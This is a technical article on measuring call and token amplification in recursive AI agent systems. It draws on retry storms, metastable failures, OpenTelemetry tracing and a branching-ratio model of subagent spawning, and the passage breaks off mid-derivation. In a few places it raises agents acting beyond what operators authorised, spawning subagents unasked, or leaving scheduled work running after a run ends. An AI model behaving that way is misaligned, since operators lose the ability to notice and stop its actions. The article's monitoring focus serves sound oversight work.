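# Measuring call amplification and runaway compute in recursive agent systems

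## How agents use compute and how retries multiply work

Call amplification is the number of calls to AI models and software tools that a system makes to answer one request. A simple chatbot makes close to one. An AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and chooses each step as it goes, can make hundreds, because it tries things, retries what failed and may start further agents that do the same. Most of this extra work is what agents are used for, but some of it is waste, and occasionally the number of calls keeps growing with nothing inside the system to stop it.

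Engineers who run large internet services have long dealt with a related problem, in which one request turns into many and repeated attempts at failing work can bring down a whole service. They count the attempts, cap them, and refuse work when the caps are not enough. Two open questions are whether agent systems need similar measures, and whether such counts could warn of something worse than a large bill, namely AI systems acting outside what their operators authorised, in ways the operators cannot promptly notice or stop. The answers depend largely on how far the comparison holds, since a retry only repeats an existing request, while an agent can also create new ones.

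### Tokens, calls and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which each represent a word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the token. In a model call, a program sends the model a text, called the prompt, and receives a response. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, links these calls. The program first sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The response contains either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or searching the web. If it contains a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no further tool request. A single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls. In this basic loop, the number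 of calls depends on what the model writes at each step and isn't fixed in advance by the code.

Each pass through the loop sends the whole history again. The model keeps nothing between calls unless the provider stores it, so the twentieth prompt must contain the instructions, the tool list, the original request and the nineteen earlier tool calls with their outputs. The total volume sent over a conversation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps (the next section gives the formula). OpenAI offers an option that avoids resending the history, but Codex leaves it off, which keeps every request self-contained and works for customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data.

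Prompt caching considerably reduces computation. If a new prompt begins exactly as the previous one did, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, so the work of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically. Changing the list of tools partway through a conversation breaks the match, as did an early Codex bug that listed some tools in a varying order. Two runs with the same steps can therefore differ in price for reasons unrelated to the task. The context window limits how many tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute.

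An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, which is another agent with its own loop and its own growing prompt. The root request is the instruction from a person or outside program that starts the work. A run is everything the system does to answer that request, including all calls, retries and subagents. The call tree is the record of which agent started which calls and subagents. Suppose someone asks an agent why a program is slow. The agent makes ten model calls and starts three subagents to look at different files. Each subagent makes twenty model calls, and one of them starts two more subagents, which also make twenty each. The run then contains 110 model calls from a single request, not counting tool calls.

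### How retries multiply

Small failures are common in networked computers, and resending a failed request often works. Retry amplification is the number of attempts that reach a service divided by the number of original requests. This ratio is barely above one in a healthy service, but it can rise steeply when services are layered and each layer retries on its own.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running), gives a widely used example of how retries multiply. Code in a user's browser calls a frontend server, the frontend calls a backend server, and the backend calls a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database is overloaded and returns errors, the backend tries four times before reporting a failure to the frontend. Each frontend retry sets off another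 four backend attempts, and each browser retry repeats that whole sequence. One click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database when it is already overloaded.

The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a taller stack, in which retries at five layers multiply the load on a database by 243, or 3⁵. The article says each layer makes three retries, but its total counts only three tries per layer, including the first. Google counts retries separately from the first attempt, so three retries per layer would give 4⁵, or 1,024. Anyone comparing retry figures between two systems has to check whether they include the first attempt.

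These products are worst cases, reached only when nearly every attempt fails. If each attempt on Google's database fails independently with probability p, the three nested layers behave like one caller that gives up after 64 tries, and the expected number of attempts per click is (1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p). That number is 1.01 if 1 per cent of attempts fail, 2 if half fail, about 10 if 90 per cent fail, and 47 if 99 per cent fail. It reaches 64 only when every attempt fails. An operator watching a healthy system therefore sees an amplification of about 1, which gives almost no indication that the same settings permit 64. Real overload is also worse than the formula suggests, because the retries themselves increase p.

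Google traces that feedback with round numbers. A backend can handle 10,000 requests a second and rejects anything beyond that. The frontend sends 10,100.

1. In the first second the backend accepts 10,000 requests and rejects 100.
2. A second later the frontend retries those 100, on top of 10,100 new requests. The backend receives 10,200 and rejects 200.
3. The 200 come back with the next 10,100. The backend receives 10,300 and rejects 300, and the excess goes on growing by about 100 every second.

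Demand exceeds capacity by a constant one per cent. The growth in traffic has a limit because the frontend in the example stops retrying a request after ten attempts. Once the traffic settles, 100 of every 10,100 requests must fail ten times in a row. If new requests and retries are equally likely to be rejected, each attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of rejection, and the backend receives about 27,000 attempts a second to serve the same 10,000 requests. The backend may well crash before reaching that level, since rejecting a request also takes memory and processor time. If it does, its traffic moves to the remaining servers and overloads them as well.

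Even after demand falls back to 9,000 requests a second, retries alone can keep the backend overloaded if it uses much of its capacity on requests that will fail anyway. Crashes make recovery harder. In another of the chapter's examples, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy enough to handle requests, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the others can recover.

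### Limiting retries and refusing work

Service engineers have several ways to contain this, and a later section covers how well they work for agents. The simplest is to wait longer after each failure, which is called exponential backoff. A client might pause for one second after the first failure, two after the second and four after the third, usually up to some maximum. Backoff alone does little if thousands of clients fail at once, because they also retry at once. Engineers therefore add jitter, a random extra delay that spreads the retries out. Clients that reach the maximum pause still keep retrying at that slower rate, so Amazon almost always limits the number of tries too.

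Some requests are unsafe to repeat. A request that times out may still have taken effect, so retrying it may create a second server or send a second payment. The Amazon Builders' Library advises retrying an action with side effects only if the interface is idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

A retry budget limits retries across many requests. Google's simplest version allows a server process sixty retries a minute, after which failed requests are not retried. Google's *Handling Overload*, the preceding chapter of the same book, combines a limit of three attempts per request with a budget for each client. If the servers are rejecting nearly everything, the three-attempt limit alone still lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level. So each client also tracks what share of its traffic is retries, and retries only while that share is below 10 per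 cent, which holds traffic to about 1.1 times its normal level. A client should need few retries when only a few servers are overloaded, so one that needs many is probably facing a general overload, where retrying is futile. Retry budgets are now routine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added one to its software development kits in 2016, and AWS's *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota in the mode it recommends for all workloads.

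Even with a per-request cap at every layer, retries would multiply down the stack. Under Google's rule, only the layer directly above the failing one may retry. When that layer stops retrying, it returns an error indicating that the layers above should not retry the request. This reduces the 64 attempts on the database to four.

All of this restrains the callers. A server also has to protect itself by load shedding, which means deliberately refusing or dropping some work so that the rest can finish. It might turn away every new request while more than a fixed number are in progress. The aim, Yanacek writes in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, is to answer accepted requests while their callers are still waiting. At Google, each request carries one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server refuses the lowest level first. Any further requests that it causes inherit the same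 level, so a server deep in the chain can distinguish a request with a person waiting from a batch job that can try again in an hour. Yanacek adds that if a task needs one call to start it and another to end it, the server should favour the calls that end tasks, because otherwise clients cannot complete the work they have begun.

Rejecting requests also uses server resources. When a request needs only a simple memory lookup, rejecting it takes almost as much work as answering it, so rejections alone can overload a server. Google's clients therefore throttle themselves. Each client compares the number of requests it attempted over the past two minutes with the number the backend accepted. Once attempts exceed twice the acceptances, the client starts to drop some of its own requests before they reach the network.

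Graceful degradation means returning an answer that takes less compute to produce, rather than no answer. *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* gives the example of Google Search, which searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded. Such fallbacks seldom run, so nobody knows whether they still work. Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to exercise the fallbacks.

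Engineers disagree more about circuit breakers, which stop all calls to a service once its errors pass a threshold, giving it a chance to recover. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, a breaker gives the system a second mode of behaviour that is hard to test, and it can add considerably to recovery time. Amazon prefers to let clients retry freely until they use up a small allowance, and then at a fixed rate. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, has the same reservation in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* about any policy that changes during an overload.

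Work can also continue after its result is no longer needed. To prevent this, Google's servers pass a deadline down the chain of calls. If server A allows 30 seconds for a request and spends 7 of them before calling server B, then B has 23 seconds. If B spends 4 more before calling server C, then C has 19. Without this rule, B might give C 20 seconds when A will wait only 2 more, and C would keep working after A has stopped waiting. Servers also use cancellation messages, which pass down the tree and stop the remaining calls when the request as a whole has failed or another server has answered it.

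A long deadline can cause healthy requests to fail when a small share of others hang. Google gives the example of a frontend that can handle 1,000 requests at once. It receives 1,000 a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so it normally handles only 100 at once. If 5 per cent of requests start to hang and the deadline is 100 seconds, the hanging requests alone would need capacity for 5,000 at once. About 80 per cent of all requests then fail, including most of the healthy ones.

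Each of these limits needs a unit, and requests per second is a poor one. Google warns against stating capacity this way because requests use very different amounts of resources and the mix keeps changing, so it measures processor time instead. Counting an agent's model calls has much the same problem, since a call can range from a few hundred tokens to a full context window.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

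Throughput counts all the requests sent to a server, whereas goodput, as Yanacek defines it, counts only those handled without errors and soon enough for the client to use the response. Brooker describes how goodput can fall to zero while throughput stays high. A brief disturbance lengthens a queue until each client gives up before the server reaches its request. Clients keep sending new requests, and the server keeps completing work that no one is waiting for, even though the system used to handle the same load without difficulty.

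This is a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this class of failure in 2021. They considered the feedback loop the root cause, rather than the trigger, because many different triggers can lead to the same stuck state. Brooker warns that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that manages by that metric will believe it has improved the system, when it may also have made a small outage more likely to become a large one. A team that judged its agents only by how often they finish a task could make the same mistake.

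Bronson and colleagues had asserted that the pattern was common but presented no data. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) read hundreds of public incident reports, mostly from the outage records of large cloud providers, with some from smaller companies and community collections. The researchers searched for three signs: a temporary trigger, a mechanism that multiplied work and kept performance low after the trigger was gone, and typical fixes such as heavy load shedding. They found 21 cases this way and added a 22nd from inside Twitter, where two of them worked.

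Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The researchers name eleven such incidents, and their table of cases lists retries as the cause in a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021. Resource-intensive error handling or programs competing for the same locked data sustained other failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, triggered about 45 per cent of the incidents, and load spikes triggered about 35 per cent. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over half the cases, engineers had to shed load to recover.

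Huang and colleagues also found that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. That is a large share for a single mechanism, though the sample is small and comes from one company. The set of 22 incidents is weaker evidence of frequency because, apart from the Twitter case, it includes only incidents serious enough to merit a public report, the reports vary in detail, and the researchers marked several cases as only plausible. The study does establish that metastable failures occur in very different organisations and account for some of their worst incidents.

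The paper also gives a safety rule, under which a system always recovers once the trigger ends if its load is below its normal capacity divided by the greatest amplification that can occur. A policy of at most two retries can at most triple the work, so a system running below a third of its capacity is safe, provided capacity itself does not degrade. By the same rule, a system with Google's three layers of four attempts each would be certain to recover only below one sixty-fourth of the database's capacity, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. Hardly anyone can afford so much idle equipment. Operators knowingly run their systems in the vulnerable range above the safe load because it is far more efficient, and accept that a large enough shock could cause an overload that continues after the shock ends.

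An experiment in the same study shows how hard it is to guess the size of shock that will cause a lasting collapse. The researchers ran a database on three servers at about 6,200 successful requests a second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. Cutting the main server's processor capacity by 78 per cent for ten seconds caused a brief dip, and the system recovered. Cutting it by 80 per cent for ten seconds caused a collapse that never cleared. Attempts tripled to around 20,000 a second, and successful requests fell by about 90 per cent, to 600 a second. The system recovered when the 80 per cent cut lasted nine seconds, and also when it lasted ten seconds but the starting load was 30 per cent lower.

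Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom, and that the fault lies in how parts interact, even when each part responds sensibly to trouble on its own. In their model, a server handles 35 requests per time step, while clients send 30 and repeat any unanswered request every four steps, without limit. After a long enough surge, repeats crowd the queue, many of them for requests the server has already answered, and the backlog never clears. Exponential backoff eliminates the failure in this model. Serving original requests before retries also eliminates it, without the delay that backoff adds.

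That advice differs from practice at Google, where servers treat retries and new requests alike. Each approach suits different circumstances. Google assumes that usually only a few servers are overloaded, so a retry will probably reach another with spare capacity. The model has only one server, so a retry must return to it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also report a case from a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. An alarm set for high latency and low goodput may miss this kind of failure.

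### Predicting metastable failures

Since 2025, researchers at AWS have tried to find vulnerable systems before they fail. Testing every combination of settings on a live service would be far too slow, so *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of increasingly realistic tools. The first is a mathematical model that tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to be retried, and gives the probability of each next change. It runs in seconds and identifies settings that look dangerous. A simulator then checks those settings in minutes, and an emulator on real cloud machines checks them in hours. Finally, engineers stress-test the actual service.

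In one simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds before timing out and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server does not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation, even though the load is only half its capacity. If the queue can hold only 35, the server recovers. The shorter queue turns more requests away during the surge, which keeps the wait within the timeout, since 35 requests take 3.5 seconds to process. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, by which time every client has given up and tried again.

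*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) develops the mathematics further, using a server with the same capacity of 10 requests a second and a normal load of 9.5, where clients wait nine seconds and retry three times. After a spike to 20 requests a second lasting 200 seconds, the simulated queue is still full 600 seconds later. Under classical queueing theory this server is stable, because work arrives more slowly than the server can finish it, and without retries the queue would drain. The model predicts how long recovery will take and how far an operator must limit incoming requests to speed it up. Here, admitting 8 requests a second instead of 9.5 is enough for a quick recovery. In the researchers' experience, models of three servers or fewer reproduce many of the problems they meet at AWS, and using them reveals those problems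 within hours instead of weeks.

The models work with averages, so they leave some things out. In one comparison, the share of requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher in the emulator than in the simulator, and the team had not yet found out why. Isaacs and colleagues accept that none of the modelling has much practical value until a test on the real service confirms it. They presented the work in May 2025 and said their goal was to rule out metastable failures in every service their company manages.

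That October, AWS had what appears to be another metastable failure. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a software fault made a central database unreachable shortly before midnight on 19 October, and engineers had repaired it by 2:25 the next morning. A separate system, which manages the physical machines behind AWS's rented servers, then had to re-establish control of a very large number of them at once. This took so long that the attempts timed out, and the system queued more. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse" and does not use the word "metastable", though its description fits. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 they throttled the incoming work and began restarting the servers that run the management system, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 the system had regained control of the physical machines.

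## Defining amplification for an agent run

Retry amplification does not count most of the work an agent adds, because each agent call usually has a longer prompt than the last and a different purpose. A measure for agents has to include the root request and everything that results from it.

### Calls per request and tokens against a baseline

Call amplification is the number of model and tool calls made by the root agent and all subagents below it, at every level, divided by the number of root requests. Every attempt counts, so a call that fails twice and then succeeds adds three. For a single run, the denominator is one. For a day, an operator divides the day's calls by the day's root requests. The metric doesn't compare calls with a baseline, so a run that makes 100 calls has an amplification of 100 whether a better design would have needed 90 or 10.

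Token amplification is the number of tokens a run uses divided by the number a baseline uses for the same task. The numerator includes the input and output tokens of every model call, cached or not. The baseline might be one agent working without subagents or last month's version of the same system, and the ratio can't be interpreted without knowing which.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems. On average, a problem took 3,500 times as many tokens as a one-step reasoning question about code and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Neither ratio is a token amplification in the sense used here, because repairing a fault in a large project is a different task from answering a question about code. The ratios therefore don't measure how much of the increase comes from using an agent.

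### Four sources of growth

The total tokens in a run equal the number of agents multiplied by the average calls per agent, the average attempts per call and the average tokens per attempt. Higher fan-out, the number of subagents that one agent starts, increases the number of agents. Longer loops increase the calls per agent, retries increase the attempts per call, and context growth increases the tokens per attempt.

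Suppose a root agent makes 10 model calls and starts 4 subagents, which make 15 calls each. Two of those subagents each start 3 more, which make 8 calls each. The total is 10 + (4 × 15) + (6 × 8) = 118 calls by 11 agents. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2 and the program retries until it succeeds, a call needs 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts on average. The expected total is then 147.5 attempts. A single agent might do the same task in 40 calls.

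These figures leave out tool calls. If every response except each agent's last requests one tool call, the tree also contains 107 tool calls, and the full call amplification before retries is 225. Reporting the two counts separately avoids confusion, because only model calls use tokens directly.

Even the number of model calls is a poor guide to the number of tokens, because later calls are longer. Let p be the number of tokens in an agent's first prompt and k the number that each call adds to the next prompt. The first call sends p tokens, the second p + k, the third p + 2k, and so on. Over n calls the input comes to

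np + kn(n − 1)/2.

The first term grows in proportion to n, and the second grows roughly with the square of n. With p = 10,000 and k = 2,000, an agent sends 1.96 million tokens over 40 calls and 7.12 million over 80, so doubling the calls multiplies the input by 3.6. Input growth is quadratic if each call adds a similar number of tokens. Bai and colleagues call it exponential, but exponential growth would be far faster in a long run.

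The same formula applies to each agent in the tree. With the same p and k, the root sends 190,000 tokens, each of its four subagents sends 360,000, and each of the six agents below them sends 136,000. The total before retries is about 2.45 million. The tree makes almost three times as many calls as the single agent but sends only a quarter more than its 1.96 million tokens, because each subagent starts with a short prompt and finishes before the prompt gets long. One agent making all 118 calls would send about 15 million.

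The table below compares the tree, including its retries, with a single agent that had no failures. It assumes that failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, which overstates token use if the provider rejects a request before the model processes it.

| | Single agent | Tree with retries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Calls per agent | 40 | 10.7 | 0.27 |
| Attempts per call | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
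| Input tokens per attempt | 49,000 | 20,700 | 0.42 |
| Total input tokens | 1.96 million | 3.06 million | 1.56 |

The last ratio is the product of the first four. A token amplification of 1.56 therefore combines an elevenfold increase in agents with much shorter loops and prompts, plus some retries. It also depends on the single-agent baseline, which by chance had a lower failure rate. At the same failure rate, the baseline would also have needed 1.25 attempts per call, and the token amplification would be 1.25.

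The context a parent passes to its subagents greatly affects how many input tokens a run uses. AWS's *Reasoning and execution cost optimization* warns against passing the full conversation history each time, because the cost of coordination then depends on the length of the conversation rather than the complexity of the task. If every subagent in the example started with its parent's history at maximum length, the tree's input before retries would rise from 2.45 million tokens to 5.73 million, while the number of calls would stay the same.

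Real agents do not add a constant k. In one run that Bai and colleagues followed call by call, the cost of rereading old context rose steadily, while the sudden jumps came when the agent read new files, ran tests or wrote scripts. The formula also fails after compaction. It is still useful for estimating what a longer loop would cost if nothing intervened.

Caching makes the quadratic part cheaper but does not eliminate it. Of the 7.12 million tokens in the 80-call run, only 168,000 are new, and the other 6.95 million repeat earlier prompts. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated tokens, the run costs as much as 863,000 new tokens. That is an eighth of the uncached price but 3.1 times the cost of the 40-call run with the same discount. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where cached input was the largest cost in every phase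 of the work, even though an output token costs far more than a cached one.

### What a record of the run needs

To calculate any of this, an operator needs a record of the call tree. Monitoring systems build one from spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call, and it includes its own ID and its parent span's ID. All spans in a trace share a trace ID, which can also identify the run.

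Each agent must pass that identifier to the subagents it starts. This is simple inside one program, but a subagent may run as a separate process or through another company's service. If either fails to pass the identifier on, the calls below that point look like a new run. Suppose the example loses the link to one of the two subagents that delegate further. That subagent and its three children account for 39 of the 118 calls, which would now appear as a separate run with no visible cause. The average would fall to 59 calls per run, although the agents did the same work.

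OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for traces. Adding this format to an agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), and the project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work. In 2026 it also asked users to help stabilise a method of passing trace information through environment variables, which are settings a program passes to the programs it starts. An agent that launches a subagent from the command line could use this method.

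Parent links are often missing even where the identifiers survive. In the web publishing system Drupal, subagent spans were not true children of the agent that called them, and a contributor had to reconstruct one trail by hand. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* calls real parent links "probably the right long-term fix" but defers them because they would change the trace structure that existing dashboards rely on.

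In *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, a change proposed to OpenTelemetry in April 2026, Krishnachaitanyakc points out that a nested span shows only that agent B ran while agent A was running, not that A delegated the work to B. The proposed field would record what started each agent, such as another agent, a user or a scheduled job. Without it, an operator who calculates fan-out from nesting alone may count agents that no other agent delegated work to.

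Agents also need distinct names. tianpan.co's *Agent Identifiability* (2026) describes an engineer who has a complete trace of a faulty run but, after an hour of matching identifiers and timestamps, can still only guess which worker went wrong. Such a trace would give the correct call count without showing which agent was responsible for it.

Cached tokens need a counting rule because providers report them differently. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, notes that OpenAI's input token figure includes cached tokens, whereas Anthropic's excludes them and lists them separately. Charting these two figures together undercounts the input of heavily cached Anthropic runs. In the 40-call example, it would leave out more than 95 per cent of the input. The opposite error is to add cached tokens to a total that already includes them. Bertram (2026), in *Monitor Every GenAI Token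 with Grafana and Azure Monitor*, describes a call with 300 input tokens, 40 of them cached, where adding the two overstates the input by 13 per cent.

The operator also has to decide how to count work that outlives its parent. A root agent may answer the user while a subagent is still running. The subagent's later calls still belong to the run, so any count taken when the user gets an answer is provisional. Scheduled work is harder to assign to a run. If an agent sets up a job that starts a new agent every night, treating each night as a new root request keeps each run's count small while the spending continues indefinitely. Recording which run created the schedule at least lets the operator trace the spending back to that run.

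Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces to save storage. A random sample gives a fair estimate of average amplification but will miss most of the rare, very large runs. A system that decides whether to keep a trace when it starts cannot identify these runs by their token use, because token counts arrive only with the responses.

### What OpenTelemetry records and omits

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems specify the names and meanings of the fields in each span. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call contains the provider, the model, any error, and the number of input and output tokens. The input count should include all cached tokens, with separate fields for those read from the cache and those written to it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking agents. A later version,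 from April 2026, separates agents on remote services from those in the local program and adds a span for a whole workflow, which could sit at the top of a call tree.

The fields published that April did not include a price, the number of attempts or an identifier for the parent agent. Prices are easy to add, and Holloran advises keeping them outside the trace and applying them later, because they change and the token counts do not. An operator can usually find the parent agent by following the links between spans, subject to the problems above.

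Retries are harder to count. One model-call span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, so a call that succeeds on its fifth attempt looks like any other call except that it takes longer. If a developer puts the retry code outside the span, each attempt produces its own span. The same run of the example could therefore contain 118 model-call spans in one system and about 147 in another. The individual attempts may still be visible in lower-level records of HTTP requests. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* specifies a separate span each time a program sends a request, and a stable OpenTelemetry field numbers the repeats. That field also counts redirects, where a server sends the caller to another address, so it can overstate retries.

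The conventions also include a conversation identifier, to be filled in when available. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires it and uses it to group the traces from each agent conversation. But a conversation can contain several runs. A user who asks three questions in one chat has made three root requests, and counting them as one would roughly triple the apparent call amplification.

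All of these conventions still have "Development" status, so the names can change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now only directs readers to a separate repository. Bertram found that an automatic recording tool still used a provider field name that OpenTelemetry had replaced in July 2025, even with the newest conventions switched on. A chart based on the new name would be blank, with no error. Even so, more traces are becoming available. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends traces from its models and agents to customers' own monitoring tools.

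### The case for measuring amplification

Recording all this takes effort. It is worthwhile if operators can't identify the causes of spending from totals, can identify them from ratios, and can then fix them.

You can't tell from a run's total token use what caused it. With the values of p and k used above, one agent making 40 calls uses 1.96 million input tokens, and fourteen agents making 8 calls each use 1.90 million. The two runs look alike on a bill, but shortening the loop would help in the first and starting fewer agents would help in the second. AWS likewise warns that teams who watch only a workflow's total cost may not notice coordination overhead until it is out of proportion to the useful work. A bill itemised by agent would provide much of this missing information.

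Some ratios are more useful than others for finding causes. A call amplification of 118 can help identify a cause only once it is broken down into agents, calls and attempts, as in the table. AWS recommends tracking the ratio of tokens used by supervising agents to tokens used by their workers, which is more specific but requires deciding which agents count as supervisors. In the example, two of the four subagents both do their own work and direct others. Counting them as workers gives a ratio of about 0.08, and counting them as supervisors gives 0.59.

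Ratios also show where calls multiply, but not whether the extra calls are wasted. Bai and colleagues found that when an agent attempted the same problem several times, its more expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. For the less efficient models, about half of all file actions were repeats. The researchers had to examine the agents' actions to discover this, because the call count is the same whether an agent reads ten files once or one file ten times.

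Some causes of amplification are easier for operators to fix than others. Operators can cap retries and shorten what one agent passes to another, and AWS advises keeping hierarchies as shallow as the workflow allows. Loop length is harder to control because the model determines when the loop ends. Bai and colleagues found that models ranked much the same by token use on problems that all of them solved and on problems that none did, which suggests that some models tend to use more tokens regardless of the problem. An operator who traces high spending to such a model can limit its loop or choose another model, but can't change that tendency. AWS gives no measurements of how much its advice saves, so the claim that some causes are easier to fix rests more on engineering judgement than on evidence.

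A spending cap limits the loss whatever the cause, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid an enormous bill. It doesn't fully replace the amplification metric, because it does nothing about waste below the limit. With a cap of 5 million input tokens, the example tree could double its consumption without reaching the cap, while a single agent doing useful work would be stopped at its 67th call. Records of normal amplification help in choosing a limit that catches the tree's extra consumption without interrupting the useful agent. A cap on a whole run also needs much of the same tracing, because the system must know which calls belong to the run to add up their cost.

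A more serious objection is that users care about results, so we should track the cost of each success. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed several such measures in a 2026 note. One is expenditure at a fixed score, the least an agent must spend to reach a chosen level of performance. It has no finite value if the agent cannot reach that level at any price. Another is Cost-of-Pass, which Erol and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer if attempts are independent and continue until one is right.

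Cost-of-Pass can rank two systems in the opposite order from amplification. Leaving retries aside, suppose a single agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the tree succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The single agent then uses 3.92 million input tokens per success and the tree uses 3.06 million, even though each run of the tree uses a quarter more. The tree uses fewer input tokens per success whenever its success rate is more than 1.25 times the single agent's.

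High amplification can also be a deliberate way to improve accuracy. METR quotes Kapoor and colleagues on AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, whose accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million. If every problem used its full allowance, going from 1,000 to a million retries would double the accuracy but multiply the attempts per solved problem by about 500. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on the value of a solution, which a count of calls doesn't measure.

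This objection is right about choosing between designs, where cost per success should take priority. But measuring cost per success requires finished runs and a reliable way to score them, which many open-ended tasks lack. An operator can count calls while a run is still going. Cost per success also combines several causes into one number. If it doubles while the success rate stays the same, the operator still has to find out whether the increase came from more agents, loops or retries, or from longer prompts.

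People can improve these ratios without improving the system. The tree without retries has a token amplification of 1.25 when measured against the 40-call agent, but only 0.34 against an inefficient agent that takes 80 calls, which makes the tree appear to save two thirds of the tokens. Call amplification has no baseline, but splitting one task into four root requests would cut it from 118 to about 30 without reducing the work.

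Teams can make this harder by setting the baseline before they change the system and publishing the raw counts beside the ratio. Both systems should also have the same budget because, as METR notes, an agent may choose a different strategy if it expects a larger one. These rules work best when teams use amplification to find problems, since a team with a target to meet has a reason to get around them. Cost per success has a similar weakness, because a team can lower it by accepting worse answers as successes.

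## Recursive spawning and the branching ratio

The number of agents in a run multiplies every other source of growth, and it can be hard to predict because subagents may be able to start their own subagents. The branching ratio, written m, is the average number of subagents each agent starts. Delegation soon dies out if m is low, but if m is high enough, the run can keep growing until something external stops it. A simple model from probability theory gives the threshold between these two cases and shows how large runs get near it.

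### How agents come to start agents

An agent harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent, including the agent's tools, its file access and the code that runs its loop. In earlier systems called recursive language models, a model could call itself on pieces of a long text, but the inner calls had no tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each inner call is a complete agent with its own harness.

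The parent can start subagents in two ways. For one to five pieces of work, it makes an ordinary tool call for each, so the provider's limit on tool calls per response also limits the fan-out. For larger jobs, it writes a short program that starts all the subagents in parallel and returns only their collected output. The per-response limit does not apply to this program, so the model's code sets the fan-out. In one of the paper's examples, the parent starts a subagent for each of the 1,772 labelled entries in a document.

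Every subagent inherits the parent's tools, its planning step and its ability to start more agents by either route. It does not inherit the parent's conversation and cannot communicate with the parent's other subagents. It receives only its own entry, relevant excerpts and instructions on the form of the answer. By default, the recursion can go three levels deep.

Lumer and colleagues tested the system on 199 questions from Oolong, a benchmark that requires combining information scattered through texts of up to four million tokens. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.36 per cent, compared with published scores of 71.75 per cent for Codex and 64.38 per cent for a recursive language model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain over Codex is 4.2 to 14.8 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 89.77 per cent.

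These results support using many subagents, but provide little evidence about recursion beyond the first level because the researchers did not vary the depth. The subagent prompts they published contain instructions to complete the assigned task and nothing about starting other subagents, so the whole gain may have come from a single level of fan-out. They also did not measure tokens or running time with GPT-5. They expect the largest recurring cost to come from each subagent rereading the shared document, and cite earlier work in which caching cut token costs by up to 80 per cent.

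Commercial products have adopted the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes model-written scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in one session. Codex used to start subagents only when the user asked. According to *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), it gained a mode in June that lets it also start them unasked when delegation looks useful. In that mode, m depends on the model's judgement as well as the user's instructions.

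### The Galton–Watson process

The Galton–Watson process models family trees and dates from nineteenth-century work on the extinction of surnames. Applied to agents, it begins with one root agent. Each agent independently spawns a random number of subagents, drawn from the same probability distribution with mean m.

The expected number of agents is m at the first level below the root, m² at the second and mᵏ at level k. If m is less than 1, the expected total, including the root, is

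1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m).

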